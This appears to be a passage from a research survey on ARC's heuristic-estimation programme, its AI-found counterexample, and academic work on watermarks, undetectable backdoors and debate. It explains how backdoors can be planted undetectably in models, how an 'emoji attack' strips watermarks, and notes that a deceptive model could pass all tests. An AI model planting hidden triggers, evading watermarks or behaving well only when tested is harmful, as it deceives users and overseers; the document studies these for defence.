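In chapter 9 of his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman asks how many of the conditions an efficient algorithm can meet for circuits. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit equals the average of the estimates for the same circuit with some input fixed at 0 and with that input fixed at 1. Neyman gives a polynomial-time algorithm that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs.

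The algorithm first collects every argument that is a valid proof of a linear constraint, such as "circuit C outputs 1 on at most half of its inputs". It adds constraints that hold automatically between versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed. It then uses linear programming to find numbers that satisfy all of these constraints. Finally, it fits an additive model of the circuit's behaviour to those numbers and takes its estimate from the model.

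On logical formulas this amounts to a kind of linear regression. Consider

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₂ or x₄).

If the negated variables are chosen at random, the formula is true for (7/8)² = 49/64 of all settings on average, so the estimate starts at 49/64. Learning only that x₁ appears without negation in both clauses raises the estimate to 50/64, and learning only the same about x₂ has the same effect. Adding both adjustments gives 51/64, and the true share is 52/64. In a trial on 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, estimates of this kind explained 78% of the variation in the true values.

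Because the adjustments are added together, the total can fall below 0 or rise above 1, as with ARC's earlier candidate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows that, unless P = PP, no efficient estimator can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs while keeping every estimate between 0 and 1. The class PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of a circuit's inputs produce a 1. PP contains NP, so hardly any theorist expects it to equal P.

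Linearity suggests why the problem is difficult. It makes the estimate for a circuit equal to the average of 2ⁿ estimates, one for each input. If none of those can be negative, a single proof that the average is zero forces all of them to be zero. One short argument would then set exponentially many estimates to zero, which would be hard for a polynomial-time algorithm to ensure.

### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

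Linearity and respect for proofs were too weak to single out a sensible estimator. Neyman's algorithm, for instance, changes its estimates when someone adds an uninformative argument. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a further condition. Their principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

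They illustrate it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 moves it to 90.5, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true total of 78. Before the first proof, the next estimate could be anything from 85.5 to 94.5, but its average is 90, so the estimator should guess that its own next estimate will be 90. The paper calls this iterated estimation. A stronger condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to expect no correlation between its error and any estimate it could make from the same arguments or fewer.

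Both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, which makes them less useful than they look. An algorithm could treat these cases specially and return the required answer without being any better at estimating anything else. The conditions also provide little guidance on simple inputs, where a designer most needs it.

So the authors tried replacing the estimator's own estimate of its errors with its actual average error over a distribution of problems. They call an estimate f of Y accurate with respect to a predictor X if E[(Y − f)X] = 0. Adding a multiple of X to such an f cannot reduce the average squared error. They tested this condition on two problems.

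The first is to estimate the average product of n correlated normal variables with mean zero. For four variables the answer is c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃, where cᵢⱼ is a covariance and each term corresponds to one way of pairing the variables. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 pairings, so a practical method might add up only some of the terms. If two people each add up a different selection, combining their results accurately by linear regression requires knowing how many pairings the selections share. The paper proves that counting these shared pairings is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the settings that satisfy a logical formula. The proof turns a formula into two selections whose shared pairings correspond exactly to its satisfying settings. Sampling can give an approximate count, but the paper's method may take exponentially long when the two selections are nearly identical.

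The second problem is estimating the permanent of a matrix. To compute the permanent, one picks one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the entries, and adds up the products over all possible picks. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. If one presumes that the columns picked in different rows are independent, the estimate is 10.5. Doing the same with rows and columns exchanged gives 12, and ignoring both restrictions gives 12.5. A natural way to combine the three gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08, which is close to the true value, but this formula is not accurate in the required sense. The regression formula is, but it sometimes gives negative estimates for matrices with no negative entries, whose permanents cannot be negative.

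Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was the wrong condition, partly because the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary. They had not found a replacement that satisfied them, and wrote that they were now interested in statistical models of a network's internal activity.

### Use by people outside ARC

Academic influence on ARC's problem is easier to see than the problem's influence on academic work. Both the thesis and the 2024 paper credit two blog posts, from 2015 and 2016, by the prominent complexity theorist Boaz Barak. The 2022 paper does not list them in its references. On his own initiative, Barak had asked the related question of whether an algorithm could produce estimates that look reasonable to a broad class of observers. In ARC's version, arguments replace the observers, and the estimator has to satisfy only the arguments it receives.

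Five arXiv searches on 6 December 2026 found one paper from outside ARC that cites the 2022 problem. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then used their understanding of how the models did this to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

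Checking every possible input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that uses part of the network's structure needs only about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95% accuracy. Proofs of about 2²¹ operations guarantee 70% at best. Much of the gap comes from small errors that the researchers cannot explain. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, so it must count a hundred errors of size 1 as a total error of 100. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be about 10.

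Gross and colleagues suggest an obvious remedy, the presumption of independence. They cite the 2022 paper once in the main text, in a sentence on future work about replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees. Their proofs do not use a heuristic estimator or any of the six conditions, so they mention the 2022 problem but do not take it up. The mention is also hardly independent, since ARC funded the project and they thank Christiano for its initial support and for research advice throughout.

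This is weak evidence that nobody else has used the problem, because the searches did not include a citation index or cover the philosophy of mathematics. The subject would fit well in that field, and the 2022 paper cites an article by Haim Gaifman in the philosophy journal *Synthese* on assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements. The only other outside attention on record is Aaronson's lecture to mathematics students in Austin.

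### Does a missing definition keep outsiders away?

ARC's other problems suggest that a fixed statement might have helped this one draw results from people outside ARC. The matrix completion questions and the no-coincidence conjecture both had fixed statements, and both drew such results. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the matrix completion questions came with prize money and Aaronson's ties to ARC helped the conjecture.

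A better reason is that an outsider could have spent months on an estimator that met every condition ARC had written down and still not have solved the problem. In their work on permanents, Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that returns one fixed number for every matrix without negative entries and uses regression for all the others. With suitable coefficients, it might meet every condition they had set for that problem. They would still reject it, which seems right, because it ignores the available arguments in exactly the cases where those arguments should help. The conditions have also changed from one paper to the next.

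However, theorists often choose to work on definitions. The 2024 paper borrowed "multiaccuracy", its name for accuracy with respect to many predictors, from research on algorithmic fairness, where the central notion also began as an informal one. A closer comparison is *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026), by Chen, Li and colleagues. The four, all academic complexity theorists, wanted the weakest set of axioms that still supports the usual arguments about probability in their field. Their theory adds a function that takes a circuit and returns its approximate probability of outputting 1. Only one of the four axioms governing this function is nontrivial. It constrains the function's local behaviour, and the correct global behaviour follows, much as Neyman's linearity relates a circuit to its two halves and thereby to all of its inputs.

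Finding these axioms also meant searching for the right definition, and Chen and colleagues say it was not clear beforehand that a suitable finite set existed. They could tell when they had succeeded because the function has a known target, the true probability, and the theory had to prove a list of standard theorems while remaining weaker than an existing competing theory. They also settled an older open problem about which axioms suffice to prove a known limit on shallow circuits. A heuristic estimator, by contrast, has no known target, because nobody has defined the correct estimate for someone who knows only some of the relevant facts. The new theory also would not meet ARC's needs as it stands, because its function allows an additive error far larger than the tiny probabilities of catastrophe that ARC wants to estimate.

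The lack of an agreed test therefore seems a more serious obstacle than the lack of a definition. Parts of the problem do have a test, however. The 2024 paper conjectures that no efficient algorithm can accurately combine two partial sums over pairings, even by a method more complicated than regression. Proving this would presumably require a standard hardness assumption, while refuting it would require only such an algorithm. A complexity theorist could attempt either without taking a view on what a heuristic estimator should be.

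## Who worked on the problem of beating random sampling?

In November 2025, ARC proposed that a heuristic estimator should do at least as well as running a computation on random inputs and averaging the results. The 2022 version of its search for estimators had no such test. The test led to a series of concrete problems, several of which ARC has since solved. ARC's staff and guests did nearly all the known work on these problems, and an AI model settled the most precise one.

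### The matching sampling principle

Averaging t random runs of a computation gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of a single run divided by t. According to the matching sampling principle, which Neyman and colleagues set out in *Competing with sampling*, a mechanistic estimator can always equal this. For every kind of computation, such as a neural network with a given layout, there should be one estimator that works for every setting of the parameters, as long as it also receives a short explanation suited to that setting. Given a budget of t runs, the estimator must:

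- take no longer than the t runs would;
- have an expected squared error no larger than theirs;
- be mechanistic.

The forum copy of the post, *ARC progress update*, illustrates the undefined word "mechanistic" with an example. Suppose the initial estimate is that a network outputs 1 on half of its inputs, and it then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. A mechanistic estimator would treat the result as evidence about only those 100 inputs. If there are 2²⁰ possible inputs, it should raise its estimate from 0.5 to about 0.50005, unless the explanation gives a reason for the pattern. Mike Winer points out in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the estimator may even pick the 100 inputs at random, because the rule forbids only assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.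 ARC insists on this rule because a deceptive model could behave well on every input anyone thinks to test.

In the simplest version of the principle, the explanation could just state the average. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a remainder, and asks for the average over the remainder in a randomly chosen context, because a short explanation can't list the averages for every context.

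This explanation serves the same purpose as the advice string in the no-coincidence conjecture, except that nobody has to check it. To defend this, Neyman describes a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one that is unusual by luck. An observer could report that the network is a lucky one but could not give a short proof, so the estimator would have to accept the report unverified.

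ARC asks only that an estimator match random sampling, because some computations leave little room for improvement. For example, a circuit might ignore all but ten of its input bits and give a patternless output on the 1,024 combinations of those ten. An explanation can show which bits matter, but the estimator still has to run the circuit to find the outputs. With time for 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and assume that the rest average one half. Its expected squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. ARC hopes for a far larger advantage on trained networks, which have much more structure.

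The principle implies, for example, that researchers could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and how each network was trained.

### Results on random and small trained networks

ARC's first experiments were on trained models and had only moderate success. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes work with Gabriel Wu, then a visitor, on transformers with one to four layers. They tried to estimate the probability that a model would favour a particular token when that probability was below 1 in 100,000. Their best method that used the model's internals beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws more samples from the inputs most likely to produce the rare event. ARC then moved to simpler problems.

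One of these concerns how often a random vector makes an angle of at most 90° with all of k other random vectors. The answer is 1/4 for two vectors at right angles but 1/3 for two vectors 60° apart, so an estimator has to take the particular vectors into account. Another problem, which Neyman's thesis had also covered, is to estimate what share of settings of the variables satisfies a random logical formula. The average over all formulas is easy to compute, but the share for a particular formula depends on how its clauses overlap.

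The Alignment Research Center (ARC) handles both problems by adding one vector or clause at a time and simplifying its description of the result so far after each step, so that the description doesn't grow exponentially. Because the remaining clauses are random in a known way, ARC can work out which information is least likely to affect the final answer and discard it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that these methods match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors. They fall further short of sampling on the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s.

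The most developed result concerns random neural networks of the kind that Dunbar and Aaronson studied. Their theorem averages over the weights for fixed inputs. ARC's problem is the reverse, to take one particular network and find its average output over random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this without running the network at all. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network.)

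They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, cumulants that summarize how the numbers inside the network are distributed. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones, which are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, measure departures from it. These departures are small in a wide random network, so ignoring the cumulants above some order K still gives a squared error that shrinks like 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

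For K = 2 and width n = 256, the squared error is 1/256², ignoring constants that depend on the depth. Random sampling would need 65,536 samples to match that. Computing the estimate takes about n³ operations, as many as 256 samples, since each run of the network takes about n². In general, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, the best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU and agreed with the theory.

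In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in operations. With four hidden layers the factor was between 10 and 100, and with eight they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. However, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method is often slower than sampling in running time, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

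The advantage is larger for rare events, which ARC cares about most. In one test, the researchers estimated the probability that an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities near 1 in 570,000, that many samples would have about a 1% chance of containing even one such event, while the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. The algorithm beat every baseline down to probabilities of roughly 1 in 57 million. That is impressive, but still far above 10⁻¹⁸, the probability of the catastrophe that motivates the programme.

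The basic technique goes back to ARC's 2022 paper on heuristic estimators, but in its obvious form it does not match sampling. Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, so the terms the method drops are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself is not small, and the same shortcut then causes an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues fixed this by treating repeated neurons separately. When they removed the fixes, the error stopped falling with width, as their analysis had predicted. ARC says it discovered these details only because it had made beating sampling its goal, which supports the view that the lack of a test had held back work on the 2022 problem.

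Beating random sampling on trained networks is still mostly an unsolved problem. By November 2025, ARC had worked out what the explanation should contain for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights, but it still needed an efficient way to sum an infinite series. In another small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

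These results therefore test only half of the principle. A random network has no hidden structure to explain, so the estimator needs no explanation. The more doubtful half is the claim that every trained network has a short explanation that makes its average output predictable. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind, and writes that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

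### The stronger conjecture

In 2026 ARC tried to remove the undefined word from the principle. Perhaps an estimator that can match sampling can always do strictly better, and strict improvement needs no philosophical definition. ARC proposed measuring improvement by cumulative squared error, the sum of the expected squared errors for budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on.

For sampling, this sum is the variance multiplied by the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but reaches only about 14.4 after a million terms. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum. Its error must fall faster than 1/t. An error of 1/(t (ln t)²) is small enough, but with an error of 1/(t ln t) the sum still diverges. ARC calls the required gain a logarithmic speedup.

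The circuit that depends on only ten bits shows why one might believe this. Each time the estimator checks a new combination, it permanently removes that combination's share of the uncertainty, so none is left after 1,024 checks. Its errors add up to about 1/8. With a million combinations, the sum is still about 1/8, because the errors start smaller but last longer. The corresponding sum for sampling passes 1.8 after 1,024 runs and 3.5 after a million, and it never stops growing, because a sampler keeps repeating combinations.

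Hilton and colleagues proved finite sums in several richer cases. One is the share of variable assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula, in which every clause has k variables. Another is the value of a contraction of random tensors, which means multiplying large tables of random numbers and summing over their shared indices. They also have a result for the covariance of the output when a random input passes through a chain of linear operators. This result holds for every choice of operators, not only random ones.

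ARC hoped to use the conjecture as a formal stand-in for the matching sampling principle. Researchers or AI systems could then search for estimators with a finite sum and expect many of them to be mechanistic. Even before the counterexample, this plan had a weakness, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points more evenly than chance would, often achieve the same speedup without being mechanistic.

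### The counterexample

ARC had worked on the conjecture for about six months and was about to release a paper when an internal OpenAI model disproved it. ARC has since released the paper in roughly its original form, with the counterexample in a separate note.

The disproof applies only to a version of the conjecture that measures an estimator's running time by the number of entries it looks up in tables of random data. Extending it to ordinary running time may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute, so ARC describes its main conjecture as very likely false.

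The short AI-generated summary describes a long chain of random tables. There are B possible states and B tables in a row, each of which maps every state to a random state. An input picks a set of tables and a starting state, and the output depends on which half of the states the chain ends in. Following a chain directly takes B lookups. A shortcut is to first compute shorter chains, one starting at each table, all from the same state. Two chains that reach the same state at the same table are identical from then on, so one can follow the desired chain until it meets a precomputed one, then jump to the precomputed chain's end.

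Let B be 2²⁰, about a million. After 1,024 steps, the search has had about half a million opportunities to meet a chain that started since it began, each with a chance of about one in a million. A meeting therefore usually comes within a few thousand steps, and the jump can skip up to 65,536 tables. The shortcut can fail, but too rarely to matter when B is large. A second part of the construction encodes the tables so that reading one entry from each in a single batch takes little computation, even though the entries look almost like independent coin flips. A sample therefore takes very little computation for the amount of randomness behind it, which probably leaves an estimator with too little to gain.

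GPT-6 Astra, a public OpenAI model, wrote the summary from the internal model's output, and Hilton and colleagues say that GPT-6 Astra can readily reconstruct a counterexample from the summary. The Lean check showed that the counterexample is valid, but ARC's researchers still had to judge whether it exposes a real obstacle or only a badly worded conjecture. They concluded that the obstacle was fundamental.

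ARC treats the result as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. This is reasonable, since a mechanistic estimator may still match sampling on a computation where nobody can beat it by a logarithmic factor. But the principle is also harder to refute than the conjecture because it is vaguer. To refute it, a critic would first have to agree with ARC on what "mechanistic" excludes, and the counterexample has removed the most promising way to avoid that argument. The principle as a single problem is now less attractive to outside theorists than its special cases.

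### Staff, visitors and independent work

The December 2026 note has nine authors. Five of them, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Winer and Wilson Wu, are on the Alignment Research Center's list of full-time researchers. The other four are James Brownlie, Eric Neyman, Yuqi Pan and Neekon Vafa. The nine thank "many visiting researchers" for contributing to the paper but don't say which authors were visitors.

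At least four of the nine come from theoretical computer science or fields close to it. Lecomte and Neyman did doctorates in the field, and Christiano has one in statistical learning theory from Berkeley. Vafa is the best example of an academic theorist who took part. According to the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Neekon Vafa*, he has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT and works on cryptography and its connections to trustworthy machine learning and statistics. One would hope to see someone with his background write an independent paper about the conjecture, but he appears as ARC's co-author.

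Physicists have taken the same route. Winer was a postdoc in December 2025 and was on ARC's full-time list by September 2026. The physicist who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* met him at a workshop on AI and physics in New York. Winer later spoke at Yale about his work with ARC, and the physicist was invited to Berkeley over dinner afterward. The problem therefore reached a university audience, but the result was a visit to ARC.

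At least one visitor, Gabriel Wu, later joined an AI company. He worked on the small transformers and wrote his undergraduate thesis on ARC's estimators. By the end of 2026 he was at OpenAI, where he helped produce the counterexample.

A single arXiv search on 6 December 2026 found no independent paper on the matching sampling principle. This is weak evidence that no such work exists, because someone who studied random formulas or permanents might solve one of ARC's special cases without using its name for the general problem. Outside researchers have worked on similar algorithms. Wu and colleagues build on work on uncertain inputs that goes back to at least 1999, and on a 2022 paper by Fischer and colleagues, who passed means and covariances through networks and trained small models that way. They also cite a January 2026 paper by Kuang and Lin on the same technique. But these are sources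 for ARC's work or parallels to it, and ARC does not present any of them as a response to its question.

ARC has tried to interest others directly through a public contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest began with random networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers, where ARC's own methods had started to fail. ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Any entry from someone outside ARC counts as outside work, but the contest ranks programs by accuracy and does not require theorems. It also encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like. A successful entry might therefore be weak evidence that complexity theorists find the problem interesting.

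Winer calls the search for estimators "great for parcelling out to academics", since each could take the type of computation they know best, such as transformers, Turing machines or a model from condensed matter physics. He says some other parts of the programme, including the use of real-world data, currently require too much background to hand over. His proposal seems better suited to outsiders than the general principle is, because someone can show that an estimator beats sampling on a particular class of functions without sharing ARC's views on explanation.

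### AI systems as competitors

Hilton and colleagues call the person-year ARC spent on the stronger conjecture "a strategic mistake, even ex ante", mainly because one could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, had thought it plausible that AI would become vastly superhuman at mathematics while still worse than people at most office jobs. ARC has since moved effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure for more capable systems.

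*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI released results on 372 of them in October 2026. About a fifth of these results were counterexamples. A typical result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing time. The results the paper describes in detail include a new restriction on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions, neither of which addresses an ARC problem. Nobody appears to have compared the complete list with ARC's problems, so the release could include a result on one of them. This is easy to check because OpenAI has published the papers.

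These figures only partly support ARC's verdict. The model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it received, so a group with a new conjecture could not count on an answer. But specialists had failed to solve many of those problems for decades, whereas ARC's conjecture was a few months old and few people had attempted it. Trying an AI system early would have taken little effort compared with a person-year of work. Besides the refuted conjecture, that year also produced estimators for random formulas, tensors and linear operators that are still valid.

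The episode is poor evidence about academic interest in ARC's precisely stated problems. A complexity theorist could have worked on the conjecture without first settling a definition, but ARC published it on the same day as its counterexample, so only ARC's staff and visitors and OpenAI had a chance to work on it. If ARC had posted it in the summer of 2026, an outsider might have refuted it or given it to an AI model that did.

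For future problems, it probably makes sense to try AI systems first and take what they can't solve to academics. A conjecture that a strong model has seriously tried and failed to settle is a better use of a theorist's time, and the failed attempts may show where the difficulty lies. The no-coincidence conjecture is an obvious candidate, since it has a fixed statement and refuting it, at least for the brickwork circuits, would prove that P and NP differ. There is no public record of anyone giving it to a strong model.

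Theorists would still have to decide which conjectures are worth stating and whether a counterexample refutes the underlying idea or only the way it was worded. This is difficult for ARC because both decisions require knowing a conjecture's purpose, which outsiders usually learn by spending ten weeks in Berkeley.

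## Which alignment-related problems did academic theory adopt, and how did they differ?

Theorists began working on watermarks for AI-written text and hidden backdoors in AI models without first spending ten weeks in Berkeley. Leading theory conferences have now published papers on both subjects, and graduate courses include lectures on them. A smaller group works on debate, in which a weak judge tries to learn the truth from two stronger debaters. In 2024 ARC released its own paper on backdoors, which contained definitions and theorems and appeared at ITCS 2025. If ARC's other problems lacked only this formal treatment and a theory venue, the paper should have been received about as well as the academic work.

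### Watermarks

OpenAI recruited Aaronson in the hope that theorems about interactive proofs would help with debate, but he ended up working mainly on watermarking. Watermarking puts a secret signal into a model's choice of words, so that someone can later show that the model wrote a text. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson explains that he wanted projects that a company could deploy, that addressed a real safety worry and that theoretical computer science could contribute to. He had feared that nothing would meet all three conditions, but watermarking did.

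A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate i a probability pᵢ, and the software normally draws one at random with these probabilities. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment research, Aaronson described a rule that replaces the draw. The software uses a secret key to compute a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 from each candidate and the four tokens before it. It then picks the candidate with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

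Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 3/4 and "large" 1/4, and their respective numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. The rule compares 0.5^(4/3), about 0.40, with 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and picks "large". The numbers look random to anyone without the key, and with random numbers the rule picks "big" exactly three quarters of the time, so the watermark does not lower the quality of the text.

Someone with the key can recompute each token's number r from the text, without the prompt, and add up ln(1/(1 − r)) over all the tokens. In ordinary text, each token contributes 1 on average. In watermarked text, the average would be 1.5 if the model always had two equally likely choices, so 100 tokens would score about 150 instead of 100. The standard deviation of the score for 100 tokens of ordinary text is only 10.

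Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect his watermark grows like log(1/α)/δ², where α is the tolerated chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. Halving the entropy makes the required text four times as long, and a list of prime numbers can carry almost no watermark because it is so predictable. He called this a "clean computer science problem" because one can prove things about the watermarking wrapper without understanding the model inside it.

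One weakness of the scheme is that the same five tokens always produce the same number, so a user who queried the model many times might notice correlated choices. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Miranda Christ of Columbia, Sam Gunn of Berkeley and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University therefore required that no efficient user be able to tell the watermarked model from the original, however many queries they make. Christ's slides at Columbia contrast this with a weaker guarantee that covers only a single response. The stronger requirement is the indistinguishability that cryptographers already demand of encryption.

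The other weakness is that editing can erase the signal. The internet company Cloudflare describes an "emoji attack", in which the user asks a chatbot to insert a simple pattern and then deletes it by hand. If the chatbot put an emoji after every word, deleting the emojis would leave hardly any of the original five-token sequences intact.

Christ and Gunn (2024) introduced pseudorandom codes in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* to make watermarks robust. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. This redundancy is normally visible, but a pseudorandom code hides it, so that any polynomial number of codewords looks like random bits to an efficient observer without the key. The key holder can still decode the codewords after substitutions and deletions. The security proof rests on standard assumptions, chiefly that it is hard to solve linear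 equations modulo 2 when some of the given answers are wrong.

The paper appeared at CRYPTO 2024, and theorists then studied the codes for their own sake. *New Constructions of Pseudorandom Codes* (2025), by researchers at Cornell and Berkeley, showed that cryptographic watermarks can be built from a wider range of assumptions. The bibliography page *Sam Gunn* lists a paper on "ideal" pseudorandom codes at STOC 2025 and another titled *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*. The project, which was partly about students cheating on essays, led to a definition, several constructions and an impossibility result within about three years.

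All this happened without a conventional first paper, which Aaronson told Filan he would write but other theorists did not wait for. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) cites the slides of his plenary talk at Crypto 2023. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), which Christ and Gunn worked on, cites his November 2022 lecture post.

### Undetectable backdoors

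Academic cryptographers posed the backdoor problem themselves, as a question about security. They asked whether a company hired to train a model could keep a secret way to control it that the client can't find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings it could.

Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the 2022 paper's authors, list three properties that such a backdoor should have:

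- Undetectability: no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one.
- Activation: the key holder can change the model's output on any input by altering the input slightly.
- Non-replicability: without the key, nobody can efficiently find such alterations.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, every model has a backdoored version that is undetectable to people who can only query it. For certain learning algorithms, they also proved a stronger result, that the backdoor is undetectable even to people who can read the model's weights. The paper appeared at FOCS, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* brought it to a wider audience.

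The technical issues that Aaronson attributed to Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa concern non-replicability. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the 2022 paper did not analyse whether outsiders could produce equally good adversarial inputs without the key. In one of the 2022 paper's two constructions for readable weights, outsiders can do better than the key holder, so the tampering would be undetectable but would give the tamperer no special power. A footnote thanks Christ and Gunn for the observation. One arXiv search and one web search found no separate paper by Gunn, Christ and Vafa, so this footnote may be the only place the objection appears in print.

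Bogdanov and colleagues prove a theorem that includes a measure of a backdoor's strength. It concerns pairs of different inputs that a network maps to nearly the same output. The strength is the smallest gap between outputs that someone without the key can efficiently achieve, divided by the largest gap that the key holder has to accept. The key helps if this ratio is above 1.

Their theorem covers networks whose first layer compresses n numbers into m in a fixed random way and whose remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The strength grows like 2^(n/m), while the altered and honest models differ statistically by only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 100m, the strength is roughly 2¹⁰⁰ and the difference is about 0.1. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can't distinguish the models with an advantage greater than that difference. But 0.1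 is large by the usual cryptographic standard, which requires the advantage to shrink faster than any fixed power of the problem size. The theorem concerns distant inputs with similar outputs, whereas the 2022 paper considered nearby inputs with different outputs, so it is a variant of the earlier result rather than a repair of it.

The critique was productive because the definition made clear what was missing. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, applied the definition to more kinds of model. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a trainer proves ownership of a model by revealing something only its trainer could know.

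Watermarks and backdoors are both now taught in courses. MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), taught by Shafi Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, gave two lectures to each subject, though its schedule lists none of ARC's problems. In Columbia University's *COMS E6261* (2026), a seminar that Christ helped to teach, students presented papers on both. AI4I's *Winter School on Machine Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2025), held in Turin in February 2026, had backdoors among its main topics and Alon Rosen among its organisers. The teachers were often teaching their own research, which makes this a little less impressive, but new students now meet these problems every year.

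### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who could not answer it alone decides who won. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Drawing on complexity theory, they claimed that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP and is probably much larger than either.

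The standard PSPACE problem shows why. The task is to decide whether a statement of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …", ending in a logical formula, is true. One debater picks the values after each "there is" and tries to make the formula true, while the other picks the values after each "for every" and tries to make it false. The judge only has to check the formula at the end. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, but a single debate has just 100 moves. The first debater has a winning strategy if the statement is true, and the second has one if it is false.

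Complexity theorists had studied such debates long before anyone applied them to AI. Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor published a paper on "probabilistically checkable debate systems" at STOC in 1993. The 2018 proposal therefore had an existing definition and a theorem that relied on no unproved assumption.

Debate's weakness as a model of AI is that perfect play may take exponentially long. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) with protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many. But a dishonest debater might still split a false claim into so many plausible parts that an honest opponent can't find the bad one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers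 have one debater split the claim and the other assign probabilities to the parts. They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, provided the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

The debate papers prove theorems, but Irving helped pose the problem, so they are weaker evidence of independent adoption than the work on pseudorandom codes. Debate has also appeared in teaching, with MIT's course description mentioning debate protocols and a student presenting the topic in the Columbia seminar.

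Aaronson continued working on watermarks, although his employer preferred debate, where the lack of a definition of good behaviour was an obstacle. In their weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever kept asking him for "the mathematical definition of goodness", and Aaronson said he would keep thinking about it.

### ARC's own paper on backdoors

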